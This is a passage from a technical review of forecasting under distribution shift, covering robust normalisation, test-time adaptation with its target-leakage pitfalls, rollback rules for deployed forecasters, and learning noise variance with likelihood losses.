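Fu and Yang blame extreme outliers because the standard deviation was, on average, more than a hundred million times the MAD. A ratio that large more likely comes from windows where the MAD is almost zero because over half the readings are identical. Berthelier and colleagues found stretches of identical readings in their data, where zeros stood for missing values, and removed them. Dividing by the MAD is unsafe in these windows, so a developer should check for flat stretches before choosing either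 method.

A spike can also be the first sign of a more volatile period, in which case a robust scale reacts too late. Fu and Yang tried to allow for this with a rule that chose RevIN for data sets with frequent structural changes and a robust method for the rest. The rule failed badly. The Electricity data set had the highest possible score for structural change, so their example threshold of 0.5 selects RevIN for the data set on which it did worst. Using the median and MAD on every data set gave the best average rank.

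GAS-Norm avoids the dependence on window length by carrying its estimates forward from one reading to the next. With Gaussian noise, the update for the mean is

next μ = ω + κ[μ + k(y − μ)],

where y is the new reading, k the speed of adjustment, and ω and κ control the return to a long-run level. The variance follows the same rule, with (y − μ)² − σ² in place of y − μ. The method is called score-driven because each update moves the estimates in the direction that makes the latest reading more probable. After the last reading, the filter forecasts the future mean and variance, and these restore the network's output.

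For data with outliers, Urettini and colleagues use a Student's t-distribution, which replaces y − μ in the update for the mean with

(y − μ)/(1 + (y − μ)²/(νσ²)).

The number ν sets how heavy the tails are. With ν = 20, a reading one standard deviation from the mean counts as 0.95 standard deviations, and a reading ten away counts as only 1.67, so one faulty reading cannot move the mean far.

They compared the methods on daily changes in the VIX, an index of expected volatility in American shares. This series is close to a test of changing noise because its average is stable while its variance jumps in financial crises. Each score is a method's mean absolute error divided by that of a forecast that repeats the last value.

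| Past readings | GAS-Norm, ν = 20 | RevIN | Fixed scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.6839 | 0.6958 | 0.6843 |
| 100 | 0.6733 | 0.6761 | 0.6736 |
| 200 | 0.6695 | 0.6698 | 0.6697 |

With 25 past readings, RevIN's error was 1.7% higher than GAS-Norm's, and with 200 the difference almost vanished. This fits the explanation that short windows give poor statistics. Fixed scaling did practically as well as GAS-Norm at every length, so following the changing variance did not meaningfully improve the forecast values. The series may also contain too little signal for any method to use. On hourly electricity consumption, RevIN was better than GAS-Norm with 100 readings and worse with 25 or 200.

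### Different forecasters need different parameters

Subtracting one number and dividing by another cannot make a skewed distribution symmetrical or shorten its tails. Zhang and Xiao therefore use a curved transformation,

z = ε + δ arcsinh((x − λ)/ξ),

where λ is the window's median and ξ its MAD. The arcsinh function is nearly a straight line around zero and grows like a logarithm further out. It turns a distance of one MAD into 0.88 and a distance of ten into 3.0. After the network has made its forecast, the inverse function, sinh, restores the original units.

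When Zhang and Xiao trained δ and ε together with the network, the method did no better than RevIN, so they chose both numbers by validation error over repeated training runs. The tuned method beat RevIN in 83 of 90 combinations of forecaster, data set and horizon. For the first transformer station at a horizon of 96 hours, the error fell from 0.514 to 0.434 with TimesNet but only from 0.394 to 0.390 with PatchTST. One unstable RevIN result on exchange rates accounts for about a quarter of the average gain. The new method also had up to 60 tuning runs per combination, which its competitors did not have.

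The best parameters varied between forecasters. For PatchTST and DLinear, δ was often at or near the lowest value allowed, 0.8. For Informer on the first transformer station, five separate searches all gave a δ near 3.95. Zhang and Xiao conclude that some forecasters need stronger compression of the tails than others.

Their formula does not support that explanation. Once the window has fixed λ and ξ, δ only multiplies the compressed values and ε only shifts them, much as α and β do in RevIN. Neither changes the shape of the distribution, because the arcsinh does all the compression. More plausibly, different networks train best on inputs of different sizes and offsets. Either explanation is a reason to tune these parameters for each forecaster instead of copying them from another.

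The median and MAD follow changes of level and scale as μ and σ do, so the equivariance proof also applies to rescaling with them. This rescaling reduces the effect of heavy-tailed noise, but the network's weights are still wrong when ordinary noise grows and the signal does not.

### Testing whether rescaling addresses the shift

A developer can use equivariance to test whether a shift has changed only the level or the common scale. If it has, normalised windows should look the same before and after the shift, and so should forecast errors divided by each window's standard deviation.

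1. Collect windows from before and after the suspected shift, each covering complete cycles, and normalise them.
2. Compare the correlation between readings one, two and more steps apart, and the share of readings more than three standard deviations from the mean. This needs no outcomes, so it can start as soon as the new windows arrive.
3. When outcomes are available, divide each squared error by its window's variance and compare the averages. This is the relative error.
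4. If the relative error has risen, refit the forecaster on part of the new data and test it on the rest.

The table applies the test to the running example. The forecaster is linear, its predictions are scored against the next reading, and the windows are long enough to give accurate statistics. The old rule uses only the latest reading, but the refitted rule may use the last two when the rhythm changes.

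| Change | Correlation of neighbouring readings | Relative error, old weights | Relative error, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.9 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Level rises by 20 | −0.9 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| All values double | −0.9 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Noise variance rises from 1 to 9 | −0.5 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Signal changes to 13, 13, 7, 7 | 0 | 1.81 | 0.19 |

If the relative error stays the same, rescaling has dealt with the shift. If it rises and refitting returns it to its original level, the signal has changed and the network has to learn the new pattern. In the noise row, refitting removes only 0.16 of the 0.72 increase. The remaining 0.56 comes from the noise itself, and neither rescaling nor retraining can remove it for this one-reading rule.

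## How to detect a harmful shift and update a deployed model

Refitting a model on new data shows how much of a rise in error came from the old weights, but the deployed model keeps making forecasts while those data accumulate. The developer therefore has to decide from incomplete evidence whether accuracy has fallen, whether an update would help, and when to withdraw a harmful update.

### What to monitor

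Input readings are available immediately, but a developer can fully measure the error of a forecast for the next 24 hours only after those hours have passed. Metering and verification often add to the delay. If verification takes another day, the developer can't fully score a forecast issued at midnight on Monday until midnight on Wednesday.

Monitoring the inputs avoids this delay, but it is a poor way to tell whether a shift is harmful. A common measure of input shift is the Wasserstein distance. For two equally large sets of readings, it is the average absolute difference between values of the same rank. The table shows this distance for the running example, with a forecaster that multiplies the latest reading's deviation from the window's mean by −0.9.

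| Change | Wasserstein distance | Squared error of the old rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.9 |
| Level rises by 20 | 20 | 1.9 |
| Noise triples in size | 2 | 16.4 |
| Signal changes to 13, 13, 7, 7 | 0 | 18.1 |

The only harmless change produces the largest distance. The change of rhythm does the most damage but leaves the distance at zero, because it reorders the readings without changing their values.

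A model's recent errors directly measure the damage from a shift, but they rise with the noise even for a perfect forecaster. They can also fall while the model becomes outdated, as happened with the weight of 0.2 when the noise fell.

Ranking several models on the same forecasts helps with both problems. The model with a weight of 0.8 is more accurate than the one with a weight of 0.2 when the noise variance is below 1, and less accurate when it is above 1, so a developer who runs both can tell when the variance crosses 1 in either direction. The developer still has to wait for the true values before ranking the models.

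### Nine shifts in road traffic

In *Severe but Harmless*, Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) tested whether such distances identify the shifts that harm two time-series foundation models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM. Both models read 512 past values and forecast the next 12. The study used three sets of road sensors. METR-LA and PEMS-BAY measure traffic speed in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, and LargeST-SD counts vehicles in San Diego.

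Each data set had three shifts: from weekdays to weekends, from peak to off-peak hours, and from one group of sensors to another in a different location. The table shows the change in mean absolute error. The distances are in each data set's own units, so they can be compared only within a data set.

| Data set and shift | Wasserstein distance | Chronos-2 error | TimesFM error |
|---|---|---|---|
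| METR-LA, weekends | 4.3 | −1.5% | −4.5% |
| METR-LA, off-peak | 6.8 | −28.3% | −35.5% |
| METR-LA, other sensors | 5.5 | +18.7% | +20.6% |
| PEMS-BAY, weekends | 4.2 | −51.4% | −48.1% |
| PEMS-BAY, off-peak | 7.4 | −52.9% | −54.7% |
| PEMS-BAY, other sensors | 3.5 | −19.9% | −20.1% |
| LargeST-SD, weekends | 55.1 | +28.6% | +8.4% |
| LargeST-SD, off-peak | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |
| LargeST-SD, other sensors | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |

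The San Diego weekends had the smallest distance in their data set, yet they raised Chronos-2's error by 29%. Across the nine shifts, the rank correlation between distance (rescaled within each data set) and change in error (averaged over the two models) was −0.47 (p = 0.20). Nine points are too few to show that larger shifts do less harm, but an alarm based on distance needs a clearly positive correlation, and there was no sign of one. The difference in means and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (the largest gap between two cumulative distributions) also correlated negatively with the change in error.

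Part of the explanation is that both models normalise each window, so a change of level or common scale does not harm their forecasts, as Bishi and colleagues confirmed on the released models. But normalising the readings before computing the distance did not help either, since the correlation was then −0.56. Off-peak traffic is also easier to forecast. When Bishi and colleagues allowed for this by measuring each model's loss of skill relative to a historical average, the correlation was +0.02.

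The choice of error measure also affects whether a shift looks harmful. In off-peak San Diego traffic, Chronos-2's absolute error fell by 34% while its percentage error rose by 63%, because few vehicles were on the road.

The weekend failure did show up in the ranking of models. Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. It stayed at 0.867 or higher for eight shifts and fell to 0.333 for the San Diego weekends, where the historical average overtook both foundation models. For the other sensors in Los Angeles, τ stayed at 1 although errors rose by about 20%. The historical average lost even more accuracy there, so the new locations were probably just harder to forecast.

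The weekend result is also somewhat uncertain. Chronos-2's error rose by 67% on Saturdays but only 2% on Sundays. Resampling whole days gave a 95% interval of 13% to 45% for its weekend increase, while TimesFM's interval of −2% to 20% includes zero.

All nine shifts change the traffic pattern. On a Saturday, for example, the morning rush disappears, so the signal changes along with any change in the noise. The study is strong evidence against using distance as a general alarm, but it did not test shifts in which only the noise grows.

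### How quickly to forget

Any update has to decide how much old data to keep. An exponential average makes the choice explicit:

new estimate = λ × old estimate + (1 − λ) × latest value.

The forgetting factor λ lies between 0 and 1, and an observation loses half its weight after ln(0.5)/ln(λ) steps. If the values are independent, the exponentially weighted average is as precise as a plain average of n = (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) observations. When it estimates the variance of Gaussian readings from their squares, its relative error is about √(2/n).

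| Forgetting factor | Effective observations | Steps to forget half | Relative error of the variance | Steps until forecasts beat the mean again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19 | 7 | 32% | 4 |
| 0.99 | 199 | 69 | 10% | 41 |

The last column shows results for the one-weight predictor with each factor. The predictor's weight is the signal variance, which is 1, divided by the estimated variance of the readings. If the noise variance jumps from 0.25 to 4, the variance of the readings rises from 1.25 to 5, but the estimate lags behind. The forecasts stay worse than always predicting the mean until the weight drops below 0.4. If the estimate follows its expected path, this takes 4 steps with a factor of 0.9 and 41 steps with 0.99.

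The fast average is less accurate in quiet periods. An estimate that is 32% too high lowers the weight from 0.80 to 0.60 and raises the error from 0.20 to 0.25, while one that is 10% too high raises the error only to 0.21. A factor near 0.99 is therefore better when regime shifts are rare, and 0.9 is better when they are frequent.

Fast forgetting is less useful when true values arrive late. If the estimate depends on the errors of 24-step forecasts, both waits in the table grow by 24 steps, to 28 and 65. Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini (2026), in *Training on the Future*, found that the best forgetting factor rose as true values arrived later. The best factor also differed between data sets, so they ran six factors between 0.99 and 1 side by side.

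### Test-time adaptation step by step

Test-time adaptation leaves most or all of a trained forecaster unchanged and adjusts a small part on data that arrive after deployment. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Battling the Non-stationarity in Time Series Forecasting via Test-time Adaptation*, introduced TAFAS, the method that most later work in forecasting revises. It freezes the whole forecaster and adds one calibration module before it and another after it. For each variable, a module changes the series x to

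x + tanh(g) × (Wx + b).

Only the matrix W, the offsets b and the gate g change after deployment. The output of tanh stays between −1 and 1, and g starts small, so the module has almost no effect at first.

Jeon, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *DBCM*, give pseudocode for this kind of update.

1. Find the strongest cycle in the latest window with a Fourier transform. Suppose it is 24 hours long and the horizon is 96 hours.
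2. Issue a forecast every hour until there are 25 windows, one more than the length of the cycle.
3. Compare the forecasts with the values that have arrived. At this point, 24 of the first window's 96 target values are known, 23 of the second's and none of the last window's. The loss is the mean squared error over these 300 known values.
4. Take one gradient step on the calibration modules.
5. If an earlier batch now has all its target values, take another step on that batch.
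6. Forecast the 25 windows again with the updated modules. Keep the original forecasts for hours that have already passed and replace the rest.

Partly observed targets do not leak future data, because the loss in step 3 uses only values that have already been observed. However, the replaced part of the first window's forecast uses 24 hours of data that did not exist when the forecaster first issued it. An operator who had to commit to a plan at that time could not have used the revision, so an error calculated from revised forecasts overstates the benefit to that operator.

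In *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked whether the new values are more useful as targets for an update or as inputs. An ordinary forecast from a batch's last window was generally better than the revised forecast from its first window over the hours that both cover.

They therefore propose updating only on batches whose target values have all arrived. With TAFAS on hourly transformer data, dropping the partly observed targets raised the error by at most 2.5% across 20 combinations of forecaster and horizon, and in several cases lowered it slightly. The stricter rule makes leakage easier to rule out, but updates start later when the horizon is long.

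### Later methods and the problem of leaked targets

Later methods mostly change the module. *Accurate Parameter-Efficient Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) introduced PETSA, which replaces TAFAS's large matrices with products of narrow ones. *Shift-Aware Test Time Adaptation and Benchmarking for Time-Series Forecasting* (2025) introduced DynaTTA, which adapts faster or slower depending on recent errors and changes in the network's internal values. Wang and colleagues separately adjust each frequency of the input and the forecast. On the transformer data with a horizon of 96, their method has 2,758 adjustable numbers, compared with 130,382 for the standard TAFAS modules.

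Jeon and colleagues found that a few patterns common to many variables account for most forecast errors, so learning a separate correction for each variable wastes scarce data. Their method, DBCM, therefore shares most of its correction across variables. Across 144 combinations of forecaster, data set and horizon, DBCM reduced the squared error by an average of 6.2%, TAFAS by 4.1% and PETSA by 2.6%. Gains were larger for the pretrained model Chronos-2, whose average error on four electricity transformer data sets fell from 0.394 to 0.321 with TAFAS and to 0.309 with DBCM.

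Some papers report much larger gains, but it is doubtful whether their updates waited for the true values. *COSA* (Im and Kwon, 2026) corrects only the forecaster's output. Jeon and colleagues object that COSA scores a batch of forecasts and then updates on all of that batch's targets, including values that would not exist yet in real use. Fentazi and colleagues describe COSA's protocol as free of leakage, although they imposed their own delay when they tested the method.

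Deng, Pechenizkiy and Deng (2026), in *Correction-space Cross-variate Interaction for Test-time Adaptation in Time Series Forecasting*, build on COSA and report an average error reduction of 25.8%. For exchange rates 720 days ahead, they reduced a linear forecaster's error by 85%, from 0.838 to 0.124. Wang and colleagues left that horizon out of their tests because the test data end before any batch's targets are complete. An adapter that waited for complete targets would have had almost no time to improve its forecasts, so the 85% reduction is hard to explain unless the adapter had access to later values. Deng and colleagues describe their updates as waiting for the true values, but the average gain needs an independent test that enforces the delay.

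Deng and colleagues also measured how often adaptation made forecasts worse than the frozen model's. The share was 45% for TAFAS, 28% for COSA and 23% for their own method. Regardless of the dispute over COSA, TAFAS's share shows that a method can improve forecasts modestly on average while making many of them worse.

### An audit with enforced delays

Fentazi and colleagues ran TAFAS, PETSA, DynaTTA and COSA without letting any method learn from a forecast's targets before they arrived. The forecaster was PatchTST with a horizon of 24 steps. The table gives squared errors when true values arrive with no additional delay.

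| Method | Station 1, every 15 minutes | Station 2, hourly | Weather | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last value | 1.801 | 1.120 | 1.043 | 71.8 |
| Seasonal naive | 0.963 | 1.484 | 1.768 | 6.46 |
| Frozen forecaster | 1.524 | 1.373 | 0.655 | 4.76 |
| TAFAS | 1.403 | 1.386 | 0.656 | 4.81 |
| PETSA | 1.502 | 1.441 | 0.787 | 6.62 |
| DynaTTA | 0.617 | 1.488 | 0.697 | 5.46 |
| COSA | 1.024 | 1.734 | 0.648 | 5.52 |
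| Regression bank | 0.661 | 1.508 | 0.624 | 4.76 |
| Online linear mix | 0.562 | 1.065 | 0.610 | not run |

All four published methods helped at station 1. On the other data sets, including a road traffic set not in the table, their largest statistically significant gain over the frozen forecaster was 0.5%. At least one method was significantly worse than the frozen forecaster on each of these sets. At station 2, repeating the last value beat all four methods.

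Two simple correctors did better overall. The regression bank corrects each forecast with six small linear regressions, each with its own forgetting factor. Their inputs are the frozen model's forecast, a constant, the latest reading and the seasonal naive forecast. The bank outputs the median of the six corrected forecasts and the frozen model's forecast. The online linear mix fits a separate linear forecaster to recent data and averages its forecast with the frozen model's, giving more weight to whichever has had smaller errors.

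Fentazi and colleagues also tried using only the regression with the lowest past error. With a linear forecaster on the weather data, this raised the error to 10.52, compared with 1.41 for the frozen forecaster. A regression that starts to fail stays in use until its bad forecasts are scored, at least 24 steps later. A median needs no scores and is robust to a single failing member, but it fails when most members are wrong. At station 2, the bank became significantly worse than the frozen forecaster once the delay reached twice the horizon. The online linear mix avoided this by returning most of the weight to the frozen forecaster.

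Breaking the delay rule made weak methods look good. One simple corrector adds a running average of recent errors to each forecast. On the station 2 data, its error was 83% to 110% higher when it followed the rule than when it could see targets one step after the forecast.

The audit is limited because it used only 25% of each series for training, which made the forecasters weaker than usual, and tested the published methods on one type of network. Training PatchTST differently changed the frozen model's error by up to a factor of 25, far more than any adaptation did. A developer with a poor forecaster should therefore improve its training before adding an adapter.

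### Adapting without the true values

Some methods avoid the delay by learning from the inputs alone. Wu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series*, froze a convolutional network except for its batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal values. They compared three options:

- leave the network unchanged;
- refresh the layers' means and variances from the latest 64 windows;
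- also train the layers' scale and shift parameters with a few gradient steps.

For direction classifiers, the training loss is lower when predictions are confident and stay the same after the window is slightly altered. For forecasts of values, the loss is the variance of the forecasts across slightly altered copies of the window, plus an optional term that keeps the forecasts close to those of a slowly changing copy of the network. A penalty discourages large changes from one day to the next. If the predictions are more uncertain than 80% of those in the validation period, the method skips the gradient steps and only updates the means and variances.

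Neither loss uses the true outcome. In the one-weight example, adding random noise of variance t to the reading gives the forecasts a variance of w²t, which is smallest at w = 0 whatever the real noise level. The other terms slow the move towards a flat forecast, but the loss gives no way to find the right weight for the noisy regime, which is 0.2.

The synthetic tests used hourly transformer data with gradual drift, bursts of noise or changes in the periodic pattern. Under gradual drift, training the scale and shift parameters reduced the errors late in the test, when the drift had built up. The test with bursts of noise is the closest to a pure change in noise, but the paper's table gives only the adapted network's error for it, so we can't tell whether adaptation helped. Errors stayed very large when the periodic pattern changed.

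The financial tests covered 2020 to 2025, split into the pandemic, the years of high inflation and the recovery. The table shows how often each option predicted the daily direction correctly.

| Option | SPY (large American shares) | QQQ (mainly technology shares) | Euro–dollar rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50.4% | 50.3% | 51.6% |
| Refreshed means and variances | 49.8% | 52.5% | 52.0% |
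| Trained scale and shift | 51.2% | 46.3% | 51.6% |

With about 1,500 trading days, chance alone moves a hit rate by about 1.3 percentage points, so most of the differences are unconvincing. But the fall to 46.3% is large enough to suggest real harm. Tests on the daily losses support this. Training the parameters made the losses significantly worse on both share funds, while refreshing the means and variances improved them.

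On SPY, the trained option had the best hit rate but a significantly worse loss. The two results may come from different runs, but overconfidence could also explain them. A classifier that is right 51% of the time and always assigns 90% probability to its prediction has a log loss of 1.18, compared with 0.69 for one that always assigns 50%. Wu and colleagues recommend the refresh as the default for market data, which fits these results. A more cautious default would be not to adapt the model until a trial shows a gain.

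### Online training, retraining and switching

Online training updates the forecaster itself as new values arrive. For example, adaptive benign overfitting refits its linear rule at every step. Online training can learn a new relation between past and future that a small correction cannot express, but the forecaster can also memorise recent noise or lose what it learned before. Jeon and colleagues compared DBCM with DynaME, a recent online method, using iTransformer on six data sets. The average error was 0.369 for the frozen forecaster, 0.361 for DynaME and 0.344 for DBCM. DBCM improved on the frozen forecaster in all 24 combinations of data set and horizon, whereas DynaME was sometimes worse than the frozen forecaster.

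The traffic study directly compared adaptation, retraining and switching on the San Diego weekends. Graph WaveNet is a network that learns how sensors influence one another.

| Method | Weekend error, vehicles per 15 minutes |
|---|---|
| Chronos-2, unchanged | 26.14 |
| TimesFM, unchanged | 23.82 |
| Chronos-2 with test-time adaptation | 27.80 |
| Graph WaveNet, trained on weekdays only | 24.67 |
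| Graph WaveNet, small training set without weekends | 29.27 |
| Graph WaveNet, equally small training set with weekends | 15.35 |
| Graph WaveNet, small training set of weekends only | 15.60 |
| Switching by timestamp | 21.57 |

The adaptation method attached a small set of changeable weights to Chronos-2 and updated them on each input window, without using future values. Bishi and colleagues first trained the starting values of these weights on weekday data. The method reduced the loss by 13.1% on weekday validation data but raised it by 8.3% on weekends, so validation on the old regime did not reveal the harm in the new one.

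The two small training sets were the same size, so the difference in error between 29.27 and 15.35 comes from which days they contained. Per-window normalisation did not make up for the missing weekends in Graph WaveNet, whose error with it was 27.85. Shortening the input window was also unreliable, since cutting TimesFM's history from 128 hours to 48 reduced its error to 23.11, but cutting it to 24 hours raised it to 33.15.

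Switching between models by timestamp requires no training. Bishi and colleagues chose the model with the lowest validation error for each type of day, which was Chronos-2 on weekdays and the historical average on weekends. This cut the weekend error to 21.57, 17% below Chronos-2's. Training that included weekends cut it by 41%, although part of that advantage comes from a network built for traffic.

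Changes in noise regime are rarely known in advance, so a switch has to infer the current regime from recent readings. Suppose that noise variances of 0.25 and 4 are equally common and that a switch chooses between the weights 0.8 and 0.2 based on the average squared reading. If it uses the latest 16 readings, its average error is about 0.52, close to the 0.50 of a switch that always chooses correctly. If it uses only four, the error is about 0.62, still below the 0.68 of the best single weight. These figures assume that the signal keeps its size and that the regime does not change within the readings used, but just after a shift the switch still uses the wrong weight.

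### What to do, and when to undo it

1. Check the instruments, units, timestamps and missing values. A failed sensor needs repair, and an update would only teach the model to expect the fault.
2. Score the deployed model, a no-change forecast, the seasonal naive forecast and a small refitted model on the same recent outcomes.
3. If all of them got worse and the refitted model is no better than the deployed one, leave the weights alone. The remaining error probably comes from noise, so correct the stated uncertainty instead.
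4. If the regime has occurred before, switch to the model that did best in it, and include that period in the next retraining.
5. If the regime is new and the refitted model is better, run a small corrector alongside the deployed model. Update it only on targets that have arrived, and put it into use when it beats the frozen model by at least two standard errors.
6. Retrain the whole forecaster once the new regime has supplied enough data for both training and validation.

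The frozen model should keep running after an update, because it is both the baseline and the fallback. For every forecast with known outcomes, the operator can subtract the frozen model's squared error from the updated model's, then average these differences over a recent period. The standard error of that average should come from blocks longer than the forecast horizon, since overlapping forecasts share outcomes. If the average is more than one standard error above zero, the operator should undo the update.

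In the one-weight example, an update from 0.8 to 0.2 is right while the noise variance is 4. If the variance returns to 0.25, the updated weight's expected loss is 0.45 higher per forecast than the frozen weight's. The difference on a single forecast, scored against a noisy reading, has a standard deviation of about 1.1, so the expected difference reaches one standard error after about 6 independent forecasts and two after about 24. A threshold of one standard error sometimes undoes an update by chance, but mostly when the two models are about equally accurate, so little accuracy is lost.

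Even this rule cannot take effect until the first outcomes arrive. If the forecast horizon is 24 hours and verification takes another day, a harmful update runs for at least two days. The system can bound the damage during that time by capping how far the corrector moves any forecast from the frozen model's forecast.

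## How to forecast the size of the noise along with the value

Updating a forecaster cannot remove the new noise in each reading, but the developer can still correct the forecast's stated uncertainty, which is usually given as a prediction interval.

A 90% interval should contain the outcome nine times out of ten. For Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1, it extends 1.645 on either side of the forecast. If the standard deviation rises to 2, that interval contains only about 59% of outcomes, and a 90% interval has to extend 3.29 on either side. If the standard deviation falls to 0.5, the original interval contains 99.9% of outcomes, and an electricity supplier that relied on it would pay for unnecessary reserves.

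Outdated weights make the undercoverage worse. In the one-weight example, forecasting the next reading with a weight of 0.8 gives an error variance of 0.45 when the noise variance is 0.25, and 6.60 when the noise variance is 4. A 90% interval from the quiet regime therefore contains only 33% of outcomes in the noisy regime. Refitting the weight without widening the interval raises this to 39%.

### A network with two outputs

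The location-scale model lets the size of the noise depend on the input window x:

y = m(x) + s(x)ε,

where m(x) is the forecast value, s(x) the scale, and ε a random error with mean zero and variance 1. Statisticians call noise of this kind heteroscedastic. A network with two outputs can learn m and the variance v = s² together by minimising the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which for each training target is, up to a constant,

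½ log v + (y − m)²/(2v).

The first term penalises a large predicted variance, and the second penalises errors that are large relative to that variance. If the errors have variance 4, predicting a variance of 1 gives an average loss of 2.00, predicting 4 gives 1.19, and predicting 16 gives 1.51, so the correct value has the lowest loss.

The loss also changes how the network learns the forecast value. Its slope with respect to m is (m − y)/v, so for the same error, a point with variance 4 counts one sixteenth as much as a point with variance 0.25. This weighting is the best one if the variances are right. For example, if a network estimates a constant level from n readings, half with noise variance 0.25 and half with 4, equal weights give an estimate with variance 2.125/n, while weights of 1/v give 0.47/n. Learning the variance can therefore reduce how much noise the network memorises.

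### Hard points that look noisy

Giving less weight to errors where the predicted variance is high does harm when that variance is high only because the network has not learned the pattern yet. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trained a network on a sine wave of amplitude 0.4 with noise of standard deviation 0.01. The network fitted the curve within 100,000 updates when trained with squared error, but when trained with the likelihood it still fitted part of the curve badly after 10 million.

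The network first learned roughly a straight line and raised its variance to match the errors. It then began to fit one part of the curve, where its variance shrank. If the typical error is 0.01 in the fitted part and 0.3 elsewhere, and the predicted variances match, then the slope of the loss (the error divided by the variance) is 0.01/0.0001 = 100 at a fitted point and 0.3/0.09 = 3.3 at an unfitted one, so the points that need the most correction have the least influence on training. A demand forecaster could therefore class a rare surge after a cold front as noise.

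Seitzer and colleagues multiply each point's loss by v^β and treat this factor as a constant when computing gradients. The slope of the loss with respect to the forecast value m becomes (m − y)/v^(1−β). Setting β = 0 gives the original likelihood, and β = 1 trains the forecast value as squared error would. At their recommended β = 0.5, a point with variance 4 gets a quarter of the weight of one with variance 0.25. This setting cut the root mean squared error from 0.0192 to 0.0064 in a test of predicting a sliding object's movement.

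Their results do not show that learning the variance generally improves the forecast value. On twelve standard regression data sets, plain squared error was the most accurate method, or statistically tied for most accurate, every time. The β = 0.5 loss was best or tied on seven of them, and the original likelihood on five.

Two other corrections change the outputs or the gradients. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) describes a network that outputs m/v and the negative inverse variance instead of m and v. The slope of the loss with respect to the first output is then the plain error, m − y. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (Stirn, Wessels and colleagues, 2022) cancels the division by v and stops the variance output from changing the layers it shares with the forecast value. The paper proves that the value then trains exactly as it would without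 a variance output. This removes the harm, but also any benefit from giving quiet periods more weight.

Researchers disagree about how often the original failure occurs. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) derives it again for data in which some target values are rare. But *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) found that networks trained with the likelihood were about as accurate as networks trained in other ways when training continued until the forecast value stopped improving. Jordahn and colleagues suspect that some developers stop too early because they watch the validation likelihood instead.

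### Variances that shrink towards zero

As a flexible network memorises the noise in its training targets, its training errors approach zero, and so does the variance it learns from them. The regression with 100 inputs and 200 samples had an expected squared error of 0.50 on its training data and 2.01 on new data. A variance fitted to the training errors would be a quarter of the correct value, so a 90% interval would contain about 59% of outcomes. Coverage would fall just as far if the noise doubled in standard deviation, but here the noise has not changed.

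Changing the loss does not solve this problem. *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) tested the β = 1 loss and a version of Stirn and colleagues' method, and both left the model overconfident. Both methods still fitted the variance to errors on the same data used to learn the forecast value.

Jordahn and colleagues therefore freeze the trained network and fit the variance on held-out data. They attach a simple linear variance output to each internal layer and average the resulting distributions. The likelihood on test data was usually at least as good as that of jointly trained networks, even when those networks' variances were rescaled on the same held-out data. For one molecular property, 200 held-out examples, about 0.2% of the training set size, were enough.

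Those tests used molecules, photographs and tables, not time series. A forecaster's held-out data would normally be the validation period, so the fitted variance matches the noise in that period. The variance can follow a later shift only if the held-out data include similar noise levels and the current level can be identified from the input window.

### Halo: better values from a second output

Cataldo (2026) argues in *Halo* that learning the scale improves the forecast value itself. Halo adds a scale output to an existing forecaster and trains both outputs with a likelihood. Cataldo applied it to a Transformer (TimeXer), a graph network (GCGNet) and a single-layer convolutional network (CrossLinear). TimeXer and CrossLinear used the β = 0.5 loss. GCGNet used a Laplace likelihood, which has heavier tails than the Gaussian and gives a loss based on absolute errors instead of squared ones.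 The table shows price forecast errors averaged over five electricity markets in Europe and the United States.

| Forecaster | Squared error, original | Squared error, with Halo | Absolute error, original | Absolute error, with Halo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeXer | 0.312 | 0.304 | 0.264 | 0.259 |
| GCGNet | 0.344 | 0.287 | 0.284 | 0.253 |
| CrossLinear | 0.310 | 0.298 | 0.269 | 0.258 |

Halo improved 28 of the 30 individual comparisons. Both exceptions were TimeXer's results for Germany, where squared error rose from 0.453 to 0.479. Germany also accounts for more than half of GCGNet's average gain in squared error, and without Germany the average reduction falls from 16.5% to about 10%.

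Halo still improved nine of ten results with TimeXer's original settings, so additional tuning does not explain the gains. The inverse-variance weighting is a more likely cause. The version of CrossLinear in the table uses two networks with no shared weights, so the scale network can affect the forecast value only through the weighting in the loss. A useful control would be to train on squared error with each point weighted by recent volatility. If that gave the same gains, the network would not need to learn the scale.

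The evidence is still limited, because every figure comes from a single training run and all the data are electricity prices. Cataldo suggests that Stirn and colleagues found no such benefit because their models had no changing volatility to learn from. But at least one of their test problems had noise that grew with the input, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

Cataldo also did not report how often intervals based on the scale estimates contained the outcome. All three forecasters normalise each window, so Halo multiplies the scale output by the window's standard deviation. In the one-weight example, when the noise variance rises from 0.25 to 4, the standard deviation of the readings doubles, but the standard deviation of the forecast error nearly quadruples. If the normalised scale output stayed the same, multiplying it by the window's standard deviation would raise the coverage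 of a 90% interval from 33% to 61%. The network would have to learn the rest of the correction from other features of the window.

### NsDiff: a changing variance in a diffusion model

A diffusion forecaster produces many possible futures instead of one value and one variance. During training, it adds artificial noise to the true future in small steps, and a network learns to reverse them. To forecast, the network starts from random numbers and reverses the steps. Earlier models start from numbers with a fixed variance of 1, even in periods when the series is much more or less variable.

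Ye, Xu and Gui (2025), in *Non-stationary Diffusion For Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, introduced NsDiff, which lets this starting variance change.

1. A Transformer forecasts the future values, and a small network forecasts their variance from the variance of the input window.
2. In training, 20 steps of artificial noise move the true future towards a distribution with the forecast mean and variance. The amount of noise in each step depends on both the true local variance and the forecast one.
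3. A third network learns to reverse the steps and to estimate the variance at each of them.
4. To forecast, the model draws 100 random series from the starting distribution and reverses the steps for each.

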